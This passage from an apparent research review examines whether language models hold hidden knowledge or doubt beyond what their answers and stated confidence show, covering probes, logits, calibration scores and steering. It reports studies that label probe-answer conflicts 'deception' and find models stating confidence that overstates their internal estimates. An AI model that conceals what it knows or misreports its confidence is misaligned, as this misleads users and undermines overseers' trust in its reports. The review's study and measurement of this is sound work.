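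I find the verdict on coherence the most telling, because it concerns the same weakness that Levinstein and Herrmann exposed with the word "not" three years earlier. A representation that is accurate and has effects, but is only moderately coherent, resembles a belief closely enough to be worth studying. It would be rash to assume that it behaves like one in untested cases. Friedman and Duede (2026) go further in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* and argue that methods which match internal directions with beliefs are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour.

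### From a probe score to a claim about doubt

If a simple classifier scores well on new questions of a familiar kind, we can say that the model's activations contain information about which answers are right. If steering along the classifier's direction also changes the output in the expected way, the model is probably using something that the direction encodes. Given both results, I think we can say that the model has an internal assessment on that kind of question, even if it is an assessment of how well a claim agrees with the training text.

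Yuan and colleagues trained and tested their error probe on competition mathematics, so its score supports claims about similar mathematics problems but very little about medical advice or a contract summary. The same limit applies to probes for deception, and Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concludes that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". Burns and colleagues add the condition that the model must be able to evaluate whether the claim is true and must be doing so when its activations are read. A model that can recognize a false statement when asked may not be doing so while it writes a story or fills in a form.

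A probe that performs well across thousands of answers can still mislead about a single one. Suppose a probe flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the model answers 95% of questions correctly. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and the probe flags 45 of them, but it also flags 95 of the 950 right ones. Only about a third of the flagged answers are wrong. Claiming that a model doubted a particular answer therefore requires knowing both the probe's AUC and how often answers with the same probe score are wrong on similar questions.

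## At which step the judgement fails to reach the answer

When a probe judges questions better than the model's own answers do, the internal assessment may not conflict with the report. The information may reach the output logits and be lost only when the program uses them to pick a word, in which case anyone who can see the logits can recover it without a probe. Or the probe may respond to visible features of the text, such as the length of an answer, which any reader could check. Together these explanations account for much of what researchers have described as hidden knowledge, though how much depends on the task.

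### Early disagreements between probes and answers

By 2023, several researchers had likened such disagreements to deception. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this comparison on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no questions based on web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and factual claims to judge as true or false (CREAK). For each question, they compared the answer to which the model gave the higher probability (the *query*) with the answer from a linear probe on the model's final activations. For GPT-J, the probe was slightly more accurate than the query on BoolQ (62.5% against 61.8%), clearly more accurate on SciQ (88.6% against 84.1%) and much more accurate on CREAK (71.0% against 50.4%).

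Disagreements between the query and the probe fall into three types, based on how confident each is. In *confabulation*, the query is confident and wrong, while the probe has low confidence. In *deception*, both are confident, but only the probe is right. The term "deception" comes from earlier work and is not meant to imply intention. In *heterogeneity*, the query and the probe each do better on a different group of questions.

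In most disagreements between the probe and the query, at least one had low confidence, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5% on SciQ, so GPT-J's output contained information that the probe had missed. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it.

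The CREAK result deserves some suspicion. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will score about 50% on a balanced set of true and false claims, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the result. The probe, unlike the query, had also been trained on labelled examples. When they trained GPT2-XL on correct answers and queried it again, it scored 4.0 points higher than the probe on CREAK and 6.9 points higher on SciQ.

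### Ranking candidate answers

An accuracy figure depends on how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, but also on where the program draws the line between them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, removed the line altogether. They collected many candidate answers to each question, gave every candidate a score, and computed

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

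K resembles an AUC computed within a single question. This restriction matters because a probe can get a high AUC across questions just by detecting which ones are hard, and that would not help it rank the answers to any one question.

The three external scores used to compute K depend only on the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of generating the answer, and the second is that probability adjusted for length. The third, called P(True), is the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct when shown it with the question. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions.

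The gap is the percentage by which the probe's K exceeds the K of the best external score. If the external score's K is 0.50 and the probe's is 0.70, the gap is 40%. The average gap was also 40% across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

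One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Two of the six candidates were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", which made eight correct–incorrect pairs. The probability of generating the answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five and the probe ranked all eight, a gap of 60% relative to P(True).

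In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts, so choosing among the sampled answers could not recover it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. Adding the missing reference answers to the candidates would have raised it to 32.0%.

Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an internal score that beats every possible external score, but they tested only three external scores. Their probe was also trained on labelled data, unlike the external scores. P(True) was the best of the three in every comparison and accounts for Llama's relatively small gap between internal and external scores, so the size of the gap depends partly on how good the external score is.

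### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed. Each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, such as adding a negation or swapping two things in the sentence.

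The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.964, even though it was tested only on logical structures missing from its training data. The answer margin had an AUC of 0.887, so the logits ranked most valid conclusions above most invalid ones. But every margin was positive, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the threshold between YES and NO.

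For example, suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.6 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.4. The model answers YES to both, with probabilities of 97% and 92%, so the answers don't distinguish them. Subtracting 2.93 from each margin gives 0.67 and −0.53, which changes the second answer to NO. Villuri and colleagues fitted the number to subtract on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The fitted values averaged 2.93, and subtracting them raised accuracy to 81.0%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well, and it requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

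Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the order of the margins stayed broadly similar (rank correlation 0.79). Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy fell steadily as the offset from the threshold grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC of the margin changed much less. The prompt wording mostly shifted the margins relative to the threshold, with little effect on how well they ranked the conclusions.

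The offset also doesn't seem to come from training on human approval, which they had suggested might separate answers from internal states. The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before this training.

Larger models in the same family had much less of a problem:

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
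| AUC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The drop for free replies at 8B comes from the model's failure to follow the format, not from the threshold. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, the model used neither of the two words it had been asked to choose from. Someone who compared only the probe with the free replies would find a large gap at 8B and might mistake it for evidence of hidden knowledge.

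### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three "regimes", or possible reasons why a model's answers carry no information about the truth. Comparing the margin with the probe shows which one applies.

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold, or a prompt that moves the margins |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Only access to the activations |
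| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

The 0.6B model is mainly miscalibrated. Only the difference between the probe and the margin could reflect concealment, and at 8B that difference is small, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.019. It can still matter for individual answers. The 4B model got 82 conclusions wrong, and the probe classified 63% of these correctly, or about 52. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have misclassified about 30 conclusions that the model got right. When the two disagreed, the probe was therefore right slightly more than 60% of the time, which is weak support for claiming that the model "really" had the right verdict in a particular case.

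One failure falls outside the three regimes. When the prompt asked for A or B instead of YES or NO, the larger models' margins were sometimes reversed. In one arrangement, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Moving the threshold can't correct this. Villuri and colleagues attribute the error to a failure to connect the verdict with an arbitrary symbol.

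There is also some doubt about what the probe detects, because a false conclusion may sound odd whatever the premises are. A probe on the 0.6B model's activations still had an AUC of 0.817 without the premises, against 0.962 with them. The premises mattered most where the false conclusion was a natural sentence with the roles exchanged, with an AUC of 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

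A second task was designed to eliminate such clues. An ant starts at a fixed point on a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model is asked whether it ends at a given position. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path of the same length, so the position alone gives no information about the answer, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is close to the absent regime. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

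The results on long paths are reassuring because they suggest that the method does not find hidden verdicts everywhere. The results on short paths are harder to reconcile with the view that nearly all hidden knowledge is in the logits, since the difference of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task. Probes may add most where a model has only partly worked out the answer, but one small model on one artificial task is limited evidence for this.

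The results also come only from models with at most 8 billion parameters and from synthetic tasks in English. The evidence from the probes is only correlational, because Villuri and colleagues adjusted the threshold on the output but did not steer the activations.

### When the error is visible in the answer

Much of the research on hidden knowledge concerns answers that a model writes freely, where the visible text can predict correctness as well as a probe can. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which two other language models marked as right or wrong. For the 4B model, a classifier using ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format, had an AUC of 0.947 under the stricter marking, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Combining the two brought no improvement. The features worked well because the models tended to fail by writing fragments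 and half-finished conclusions, which a reader can see.

Labels can create a similar illusion. In an earlier version of the experiment, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference answer. Such labels partly measure wording, so anything in the activations that reflects the wording will predict them, even on new kinds of problem. Proper marking cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. On new kinds of problem, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted correctness better than all the probes that read the activations before the answer began. Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this kind of experiment can't show that the activations contain anything more.

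Similar problems affect the detection of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or lack support in the source. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone often predicted hallucinations at least as well as more elaborate methods. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six sets of test questions. In four of the sets, the prompt itself contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a score based only on similarity of wording had an AUC of 0.98.

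Some probes still work when these clues are removed. On HaluBench, a set of freely generated answers, the wording score was at chance, but the best probes trained on labels had AUCs of about 0.91. On RAGTruth, where models answered from supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a probe with an AUC of 0.894 on a task where length alone had 0.664. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's AUC to 0.881, so length explained very little of its success. These checks are weaker than a classifier trained on ten features of the answer, so some of the remaining signal may still be visible in the text.

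### Losses before the final step

A wrong threshold affects the last step, but information can also fade earlier. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Probes could still read information about the letters from the early and middle layers. Datta and colleagues found a few components in the last two layers that lower the logit of the correct count, which they describe as active suppression.

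Part of this pattern could have a simpler cause, a badly placed threshold, because the Qwen and Gemma models gave the same count, usually 1, to most questions. Datta and colleagues got stronger evidence for suppression by copying activations from one prompt into another and measuring the change in the logits, which cancels out a constant preference for "1". But they used only prompts for which the model already favoured the right count. Their experiment therefore shows that some late components work against correct answers, but does not directly show that they cause the wrong ones.

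Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, propose a different account. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. In later layers, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, as random directions would be. Accuracy improved when they adjusted the activations so that the second probe's values matched the first's. If this account is right, the output depends on the wrong directions, and moving a threshold would not be enough. In the logic task, by contrast, the output's direction separated valid from invalid conclusions about 75% as well as the probe's direction in the 0.6B model, and equally well in the 4B model.

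The two accounts may apply to different questions. On BBQ, a test of social bias, "undetermined" is the right choice for about half the questions, but Llama-3.1-8B chose it only 13% to 27% of the time. The probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time and were much more accurate. A constant penalty on "undetermined" would produce this kind of shortfall, so I would want to see how much of the gap closes when a single number is added to that option's score before concluding that the directions are the cause.

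The logits may also contain information that the margin between two answers doesn't show. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a certain object was in a picture. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly reflected factors that affected the answer, such as noise in the picture. A larger set of top logits also revealed details the question had not mentioned, such as the object's size and material. If a probe beats the answer margin, a researcher should therefore also try a classifier on the other top logits before calling the information hidden.

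### Does this carry over to factual questions?

A misplaced threshold can't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, because K has no threshold and doesn't change when every candidate's score shifts by the same amount. The comparable figure in the logic task is the relative difference between the probe and the margin, which is about 9% for the smallest model and 1% for the largest, although K and an AUC across questions are not quite the same measure. The claim that nearly everything hidden is already in the logits therefore doesn't simply transfer to factual questions.

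One reason may be that the logic task gives the model a conclusion to judge, while a factual question also requires it to produce the right name. P(True) removes that requirement, so it is the external score most like the answer margin. The small gap for Llama suggests that P(True) can recover much of what the probe finds. In the other models, its accuracy may have been lower because Gekhman and colleagues asked for the letters A and B, the kind of label that reversed some margins in the logic task. P(True) was too accurate for a complete reversal, but asking for a plain "yes" or "no" would easily test whether the letters lowered its accuracy.

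Multiple-choice tests also show the model the right answer, and the gap on factual knowledge nearly disappears. Park and colleagues found that probes improved on the models' accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on the science questions of MMLU and ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the improvement was around 20 points. Some of that may reflect the style of the answers, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that wording alone distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.69.

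In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue that much hidden knowledge consists of facts that a model can state in the right context. They gave models the passage of Wikipedia leading up to a fact and asked for the next piece of information. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 supplied 95% to 98% of the facts, but for 25% to 33% of them, the models could not reliably answer questions without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models could complete but not recall directly. The gap is partly due to the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. Still, no probe is needed to find a fact that the model states when someone changes the prompt.

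When recall fails, it often seems to fail at the start of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in each of 16 models. The cue gives away part of the answer, so a correction doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. But the model was closer to producing some of the missing answers than others. The cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors when the right first token was the model's second to fifth choice, and fewer than a third when it ranked below the top thousand.

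The same experiments suggest that a model's doubt is easier to detect than the right answer. Sok and colleagues measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible first tokens. This spread predicted errors in all 16 models, with AUCs between about 0.6 and 0.85. The reader sees a single confident name, but a program with access to the probabilities could have flagged many of the errors. For factual questions, output scores therefore seem to capture much of the uncertainty about an answer. It remains open whether models also hold correct answers that only a probe can find.

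### In what order to run the controls

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks, since any of them may explain the apparent conflict and make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Check the labels.** Have independent judges mark a sample of answers. If correctness depends on shared keywords, mark the answers again before training any probe.
2. **Try to predict errors from the text.** Train a classifier on the length, format and completeness of the answer and on the difficulty of the question, and test it on new kinds of question. For a verification task, remove the premises and see how much of the signal remains.
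3. **Read the output scores.** Use the answer margin for a choice between two words. For a free answer, use the spread of probabilities at the first token of the answer, and show the answer to the model again with a yes-or-no question about whether it is correct. Include the other top logits if they are available.
4. **Move the threshold and change the prompt.** Fit one number on some questions and test it on others. Try worked examples, different answer labels and room for reasoning, and count replies that ignore the format separately.
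5. **Compare the probe with the best of these.** Give the rival classifiers the same labelled training data, and report the difference with a confidence interval for each model and kind of question. If a clear difference remains, steer the activations to find out whether the model uses what the probe detects.

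## Comparing stated confidence with internal confidence

If a model rates its confidence in an answer at 90% while its activations or output probabilities indicate a much lower chance of being right, its stated and internal confidence seem to conflict, provided the two numbers estimate the same thing. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that they often estimate different things.

### Five ways to measure confidence

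Suppose a model has answered "Canberra" to a question about the capital of Australia. The simplest way to measure its confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100 or a label such as "almost certain". This number or label is the model's stated confidence. Getting it requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the only measure of confidence that ordinary users normally see.

A researcher can also look at the probability that the model assigned to "Canberra" as the next token. For longer answers, researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities and take the exponential of that average, so that an answer doesn't score lower just for being long. These probabilities are often too extreme. *Temperature scaling* corrects them by dividing all logits by a constant, chosen using separate questions, before the softmax step. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use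 Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that the best constant for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 4.1. If the logits of two options differ by 4, the preferred option has a probability of 98% before this correction and 73% after it.

A third measure is P(True), the probability that the model labels its own answer correct. Gekhman and colleagues used it to rank candidate answers. The method goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). According to Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were fairly well calibrated on many tasks.

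Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly, choosing tokens with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten replies are "Canberra", the confidence in that answer is 0.7. A refinement called *semantic entropy* groups replies with the same meaning before measuring how widely they vary. The fifth measure is the score of a probe, which has an advantage because the probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling also uses these marks, but only to fit a single number, and the other methods don't use them.

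### Scoring the estimates

Suppose a model gives ten answers, rates each at 90%, and gets six right. A probe gives the six right answers a score of 0.8 and the four wrong ones 0.3. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of such estimates,

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The ratings score (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33, and the probe scores (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.06.

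The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures only calibration. It is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The ratings form a single group, so their ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The probe has two groups, with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3, and its ECE is 0.24.

| Confidence in the ten answers | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
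|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Probe: 0.8 for the right answers, 0.3 for the wrong ones | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.0 |

A model that rated every answer at 60% would have a perfect ECE, although its ratings could not warn anyone about a particular answer. The Brier score avoids this trap because it combines calibration with the ability to sort answers:

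B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the share of right answers in each group differs from the overall share. Uncertainty is s(1 − s), where *s* is the overall share, or 0.24 here. The ratings at 90% score 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 and the probe scores 0.06 − 0.24 + 0.24, so almost all of the probe's advantage comes from resolution.

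*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three measures of confidence on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence, after adjustment for calibration, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement among samples had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy. AUC and resolution matter more than ECE for showing that a model doubted a particular answer, because the measure has to distinguish that answer from others.

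### How much better the probes do

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked five open models to estimate their chance of success before and after answering questions on factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. Both times, Kale trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the request for an estimate, just before the model gave it.

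The probes separated right from wrong answers better than the ratings did in all three areas. Their AUC was higher by 0.10 to 0.11 on factual recall, 0.09 to 0.15 on logical reasoning and 0.05 to 0.07 on mathematics. Their ECE was also lower by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual recall and logic. But the probes were still far from reliable. Even after the model had answered, their AUC was 0.76 on factual recall, 0.72 on logic and 0.67 on mathematics, which means that in about a quarter to a third of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they scored the wrong one higher.

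In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the difference in calibration was much larger. This experiment used two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The probe read the activations between the reasoning and the answer, and its training data came only from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

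| Questions | Share of answers right | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model was much less accurate on harder questions but didn't lower its confidence ratings to match, while the probe's estimates fell with its accuracy. The ratings would have badly misled anyone who relied on them for SimpleQA, where the model was almost always wrong.

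The probe was much worse at choosing among several answers to the same question. Its AUC within a question was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for the other model, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions a model can answer correctly. Kale's results suggest the same, since probes had an AUC of 0.70 on factual recall using only activations from before the model had written anything.

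Some of this information may be in the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Probes at deeper layers did better, so the wording may not account for all of the information.

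A low score from such a probe may therefore mean that the model tends to get this kind of question wrong. This can still count as doubt, just as a student who knows she is bad at dates has reason to doubt any date she gives. But she may not have noticed anything wrong with a particular date or have a better one in mind. A claim that a model has a hidden doubt should likewise not imply that it has detected a specific error or has a better answer.

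### Separate directions in the activations

If a model's activations contain a better estimate of its accuracy than its stated rating, the model must base the rating on something else or use the estimate badly. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated the cause by training one probe on the activations to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. They computed the cosine similarity of the two probes' weights, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has the information needed for an accurate rating but does not use it to produce the rating.

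The right angle between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence than it seems, because probes at right angles can still give readings that rise and fall together. Suppose the activations are just two numbers and each probe reads one of them. If the two numbers always rise and fall together, so do the readings. The model was also doing different tasks in the experiment's two cases, solving the problem in one and only rating its chances in the other.

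The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means instead, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when the prompt asked for a rating followed by a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But they say they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the wording of the request may have been enough to cause the reversal.

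Their steering experiments provide better evidence that the model uses the stated-confidence direction. Moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations along this direction changed its average rating on mathematics problems from 45% to as little as 18% or as much as 86%. They then adjusted the steering strength for each question so that the rating would match the accuracy probe's estimate. This reduced the ECE on mathematics by a factor of 3 to 11, depending on the model, although they claim a factor of 4 to 7. The estimates came from the probe, so the result shows that the rating can reflect a good estimate if one is supplied from outside the model.

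*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) similarly found a direction associated with overconfidence, and weakening it improved both ECE and Brier score, usually most at moderate strength. In the example of the ten answers, lowering every rating from 90% to 60% would also improve both scores. The improvement could therefore come from reducing a general push towards high ratings, much like the constant offset that made a small model answer YES to everything, even if the model had no doubt about any particular answer.

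### What ratings predict when a model may decline

A confidence estimate should affect what a model does. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked them again with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. Its output probabilities from the first round were a better predictor of declining than question difficulty was. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

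They also steered Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, along a direction that separated high from low confidence. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the questions at one extreme and 7.0% at the other, compared with 28.2% without steering. The choice of direction partly explains this very large effect. The researchers found the direction by contrasting questions on which the model clearly preferred answering to declining with questions on which that preference was weak. Steering along it should therefore change how often the model declines, whether or not the direction represents the chance of being right.

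In all four models, the stated confidence ratings helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the output probabilities. But the ratings were worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.3 to 0.4.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing what would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average. Output probabilities predicted both about equally well.

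Honest confidence estimates could also produce this result. If a model shows every answer it rates above 70%, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly but its errors imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the output probabilities could predict and tested what remained. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.49. This is evidence against honest estimates as the explanation, as long as the output probabilities capture most of the evidence about the answer. They probably capture less of it in reasoning models, where confidence can develop during the reasoning.

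Similarly, a probe on Gemma 4 31B's activations right after its answer predicted the later decision with an AUC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.66. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is best understood as readiness to stand by the answer.

A lawyer can commit fully to a case that she privately gives a 30% chance of winning without contradicting herself. Likewise, if a model's 90% rating expresses commitment in this sense, it does not contradict a probe score of 0.3. But the reader asked how likely the answer was to be right and will read the rating as that probability. The report therefore still conveys too much assurance, and the condition of conflict can hold. In that case, the fault may be that the model reported its commitment when asked for a probability, rather than that it misstated its own estimate.

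### Different wordings, different ratings

Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked. Ghosh and colleagues requested it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the choice, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and passing scored zero. If the three requests measured the same thing, they should have ranked the answers in much the same order, and the researchers had set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.13 between number and label, 0.25 between label and choice, and −0.07 between number and choice.

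Under this scoring, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer. But the models passed on 26.8% of the answers rated at 90 or higher. Either the ratings were too high or the models ignored the scoring rule, and both are plausible because the largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

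The low correlations partly reflect how little the ratings varied. Of the 15,000 ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which left little variation for another measure to match. The ratings are still hard to use, though. If one wording produces a rating of 95 and another produces "mostly guessing" from the same model, a researcher could create or remove a conflict with the probe by choosing the wording. A claim of conflict should therefore rest on several wordings.

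### Signals that separate during a conversation

Measures of confidence that agree on a model's first answer may disagree on its next one. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions. After each answer, Tran asked the model to answer again, agreed with its answer, or called the answer wrong and supplied either a false answer or the right one. Tran trained a probe on the first answers and applied it to the later ones without retraining. The table gives the average change in each measure from the first answer to the second.

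| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Probability of the answer's tokens | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Supplies a false answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Supplies the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Asking a question again adds no evidence, so a measure of belief should hardly change. Only P(True) stayed steady. Stated confidence fell regardless of the message, as if it depended on the length of the conversation. Token probabilities may have risen because models repeat themselves fluently. The probe's output rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so Tran concludes that the probe tracked the answer the model currently held rather than the truth.

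This pattern of changes is specific to one model. When questions outside the probe's training data were repeated, the probe's score for persistent errors still rose in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but the effect was small and uncertain in one other model and reversed in three. Disagreement between the measures did recur across models.

Tran argues that if two measures respond to different messages and disagree about the same conversation, they cannot both estimate a single underlying confidence. This holds for perfect measures, but less clearly for imperfect ones. Two thermometers measuring the same air will disagree if one hangs in the sun. Similarly, a probe trained on first answers may misjudge second answers because the activations of a longer conversation differ in ways unrelated to belief. The changes in accuracy fit this explanation. After the model received a false answer, the probe's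 AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while that of P(True) remained at about 0.86.

### One doubt or several signals

These results can be interpreted in two ways. The model may have a single doubt about its answer, which the probe detects but the stated rating leaves out. Or the network may contain several signals that serve different purposes, such as choosing the next token, repeating an earlier answer or deciding whether to decline, and none of them is the model's doubt.

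The best evidence that a model has a single internal estimate of its confidence is that several measures share a source. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the information behind a confidence rating forms while the model answers. The model stores it at the first token after the answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating. This information also includes more than the token probabilities do. Kumaran and colleagues found that activations just before the answer could predict much of the variation in both ratings and output probabilities, and that neither measure added much information beyond those activations. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, probes and sampled answers agreed moderately, but the ratings hardly agreed with either. This would be expected if the model had one underlying estimate and its ratings expressed it badly.

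The results on commitment are harder to explain if the rating is just a noisy version of the internal estimate. The part of the rating left over after removing the output probabilities still predicted what the model would do, which mere noise would not. Something other than the chance of being right affects the rating, and a probe trained on correctness would miss it.

A mixture of the two readings fits the evidence best. Models seem to have a fairly general signal for how likely they are to get a question right, and it affects several measures. It affects the stated rating only weakly, alongside other influences, including tendencies to give high numbers and to stand by the answer. On this view, it is reasonable to call the signal "the model's doubt" when several internal measures agree about an answer, but much less reasonable when the claim rests on a single probe. The most direct test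 would be to steer the proposed signal and check whether P(True), agreement among samples and the stated rating all change together.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that when one AI component passes a search query or a command to another, the text can be identical whether the first component chose confidently or was nearly tied between two options. The next component then treats the choice as settled.

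### Training a model to state the probe's estimate

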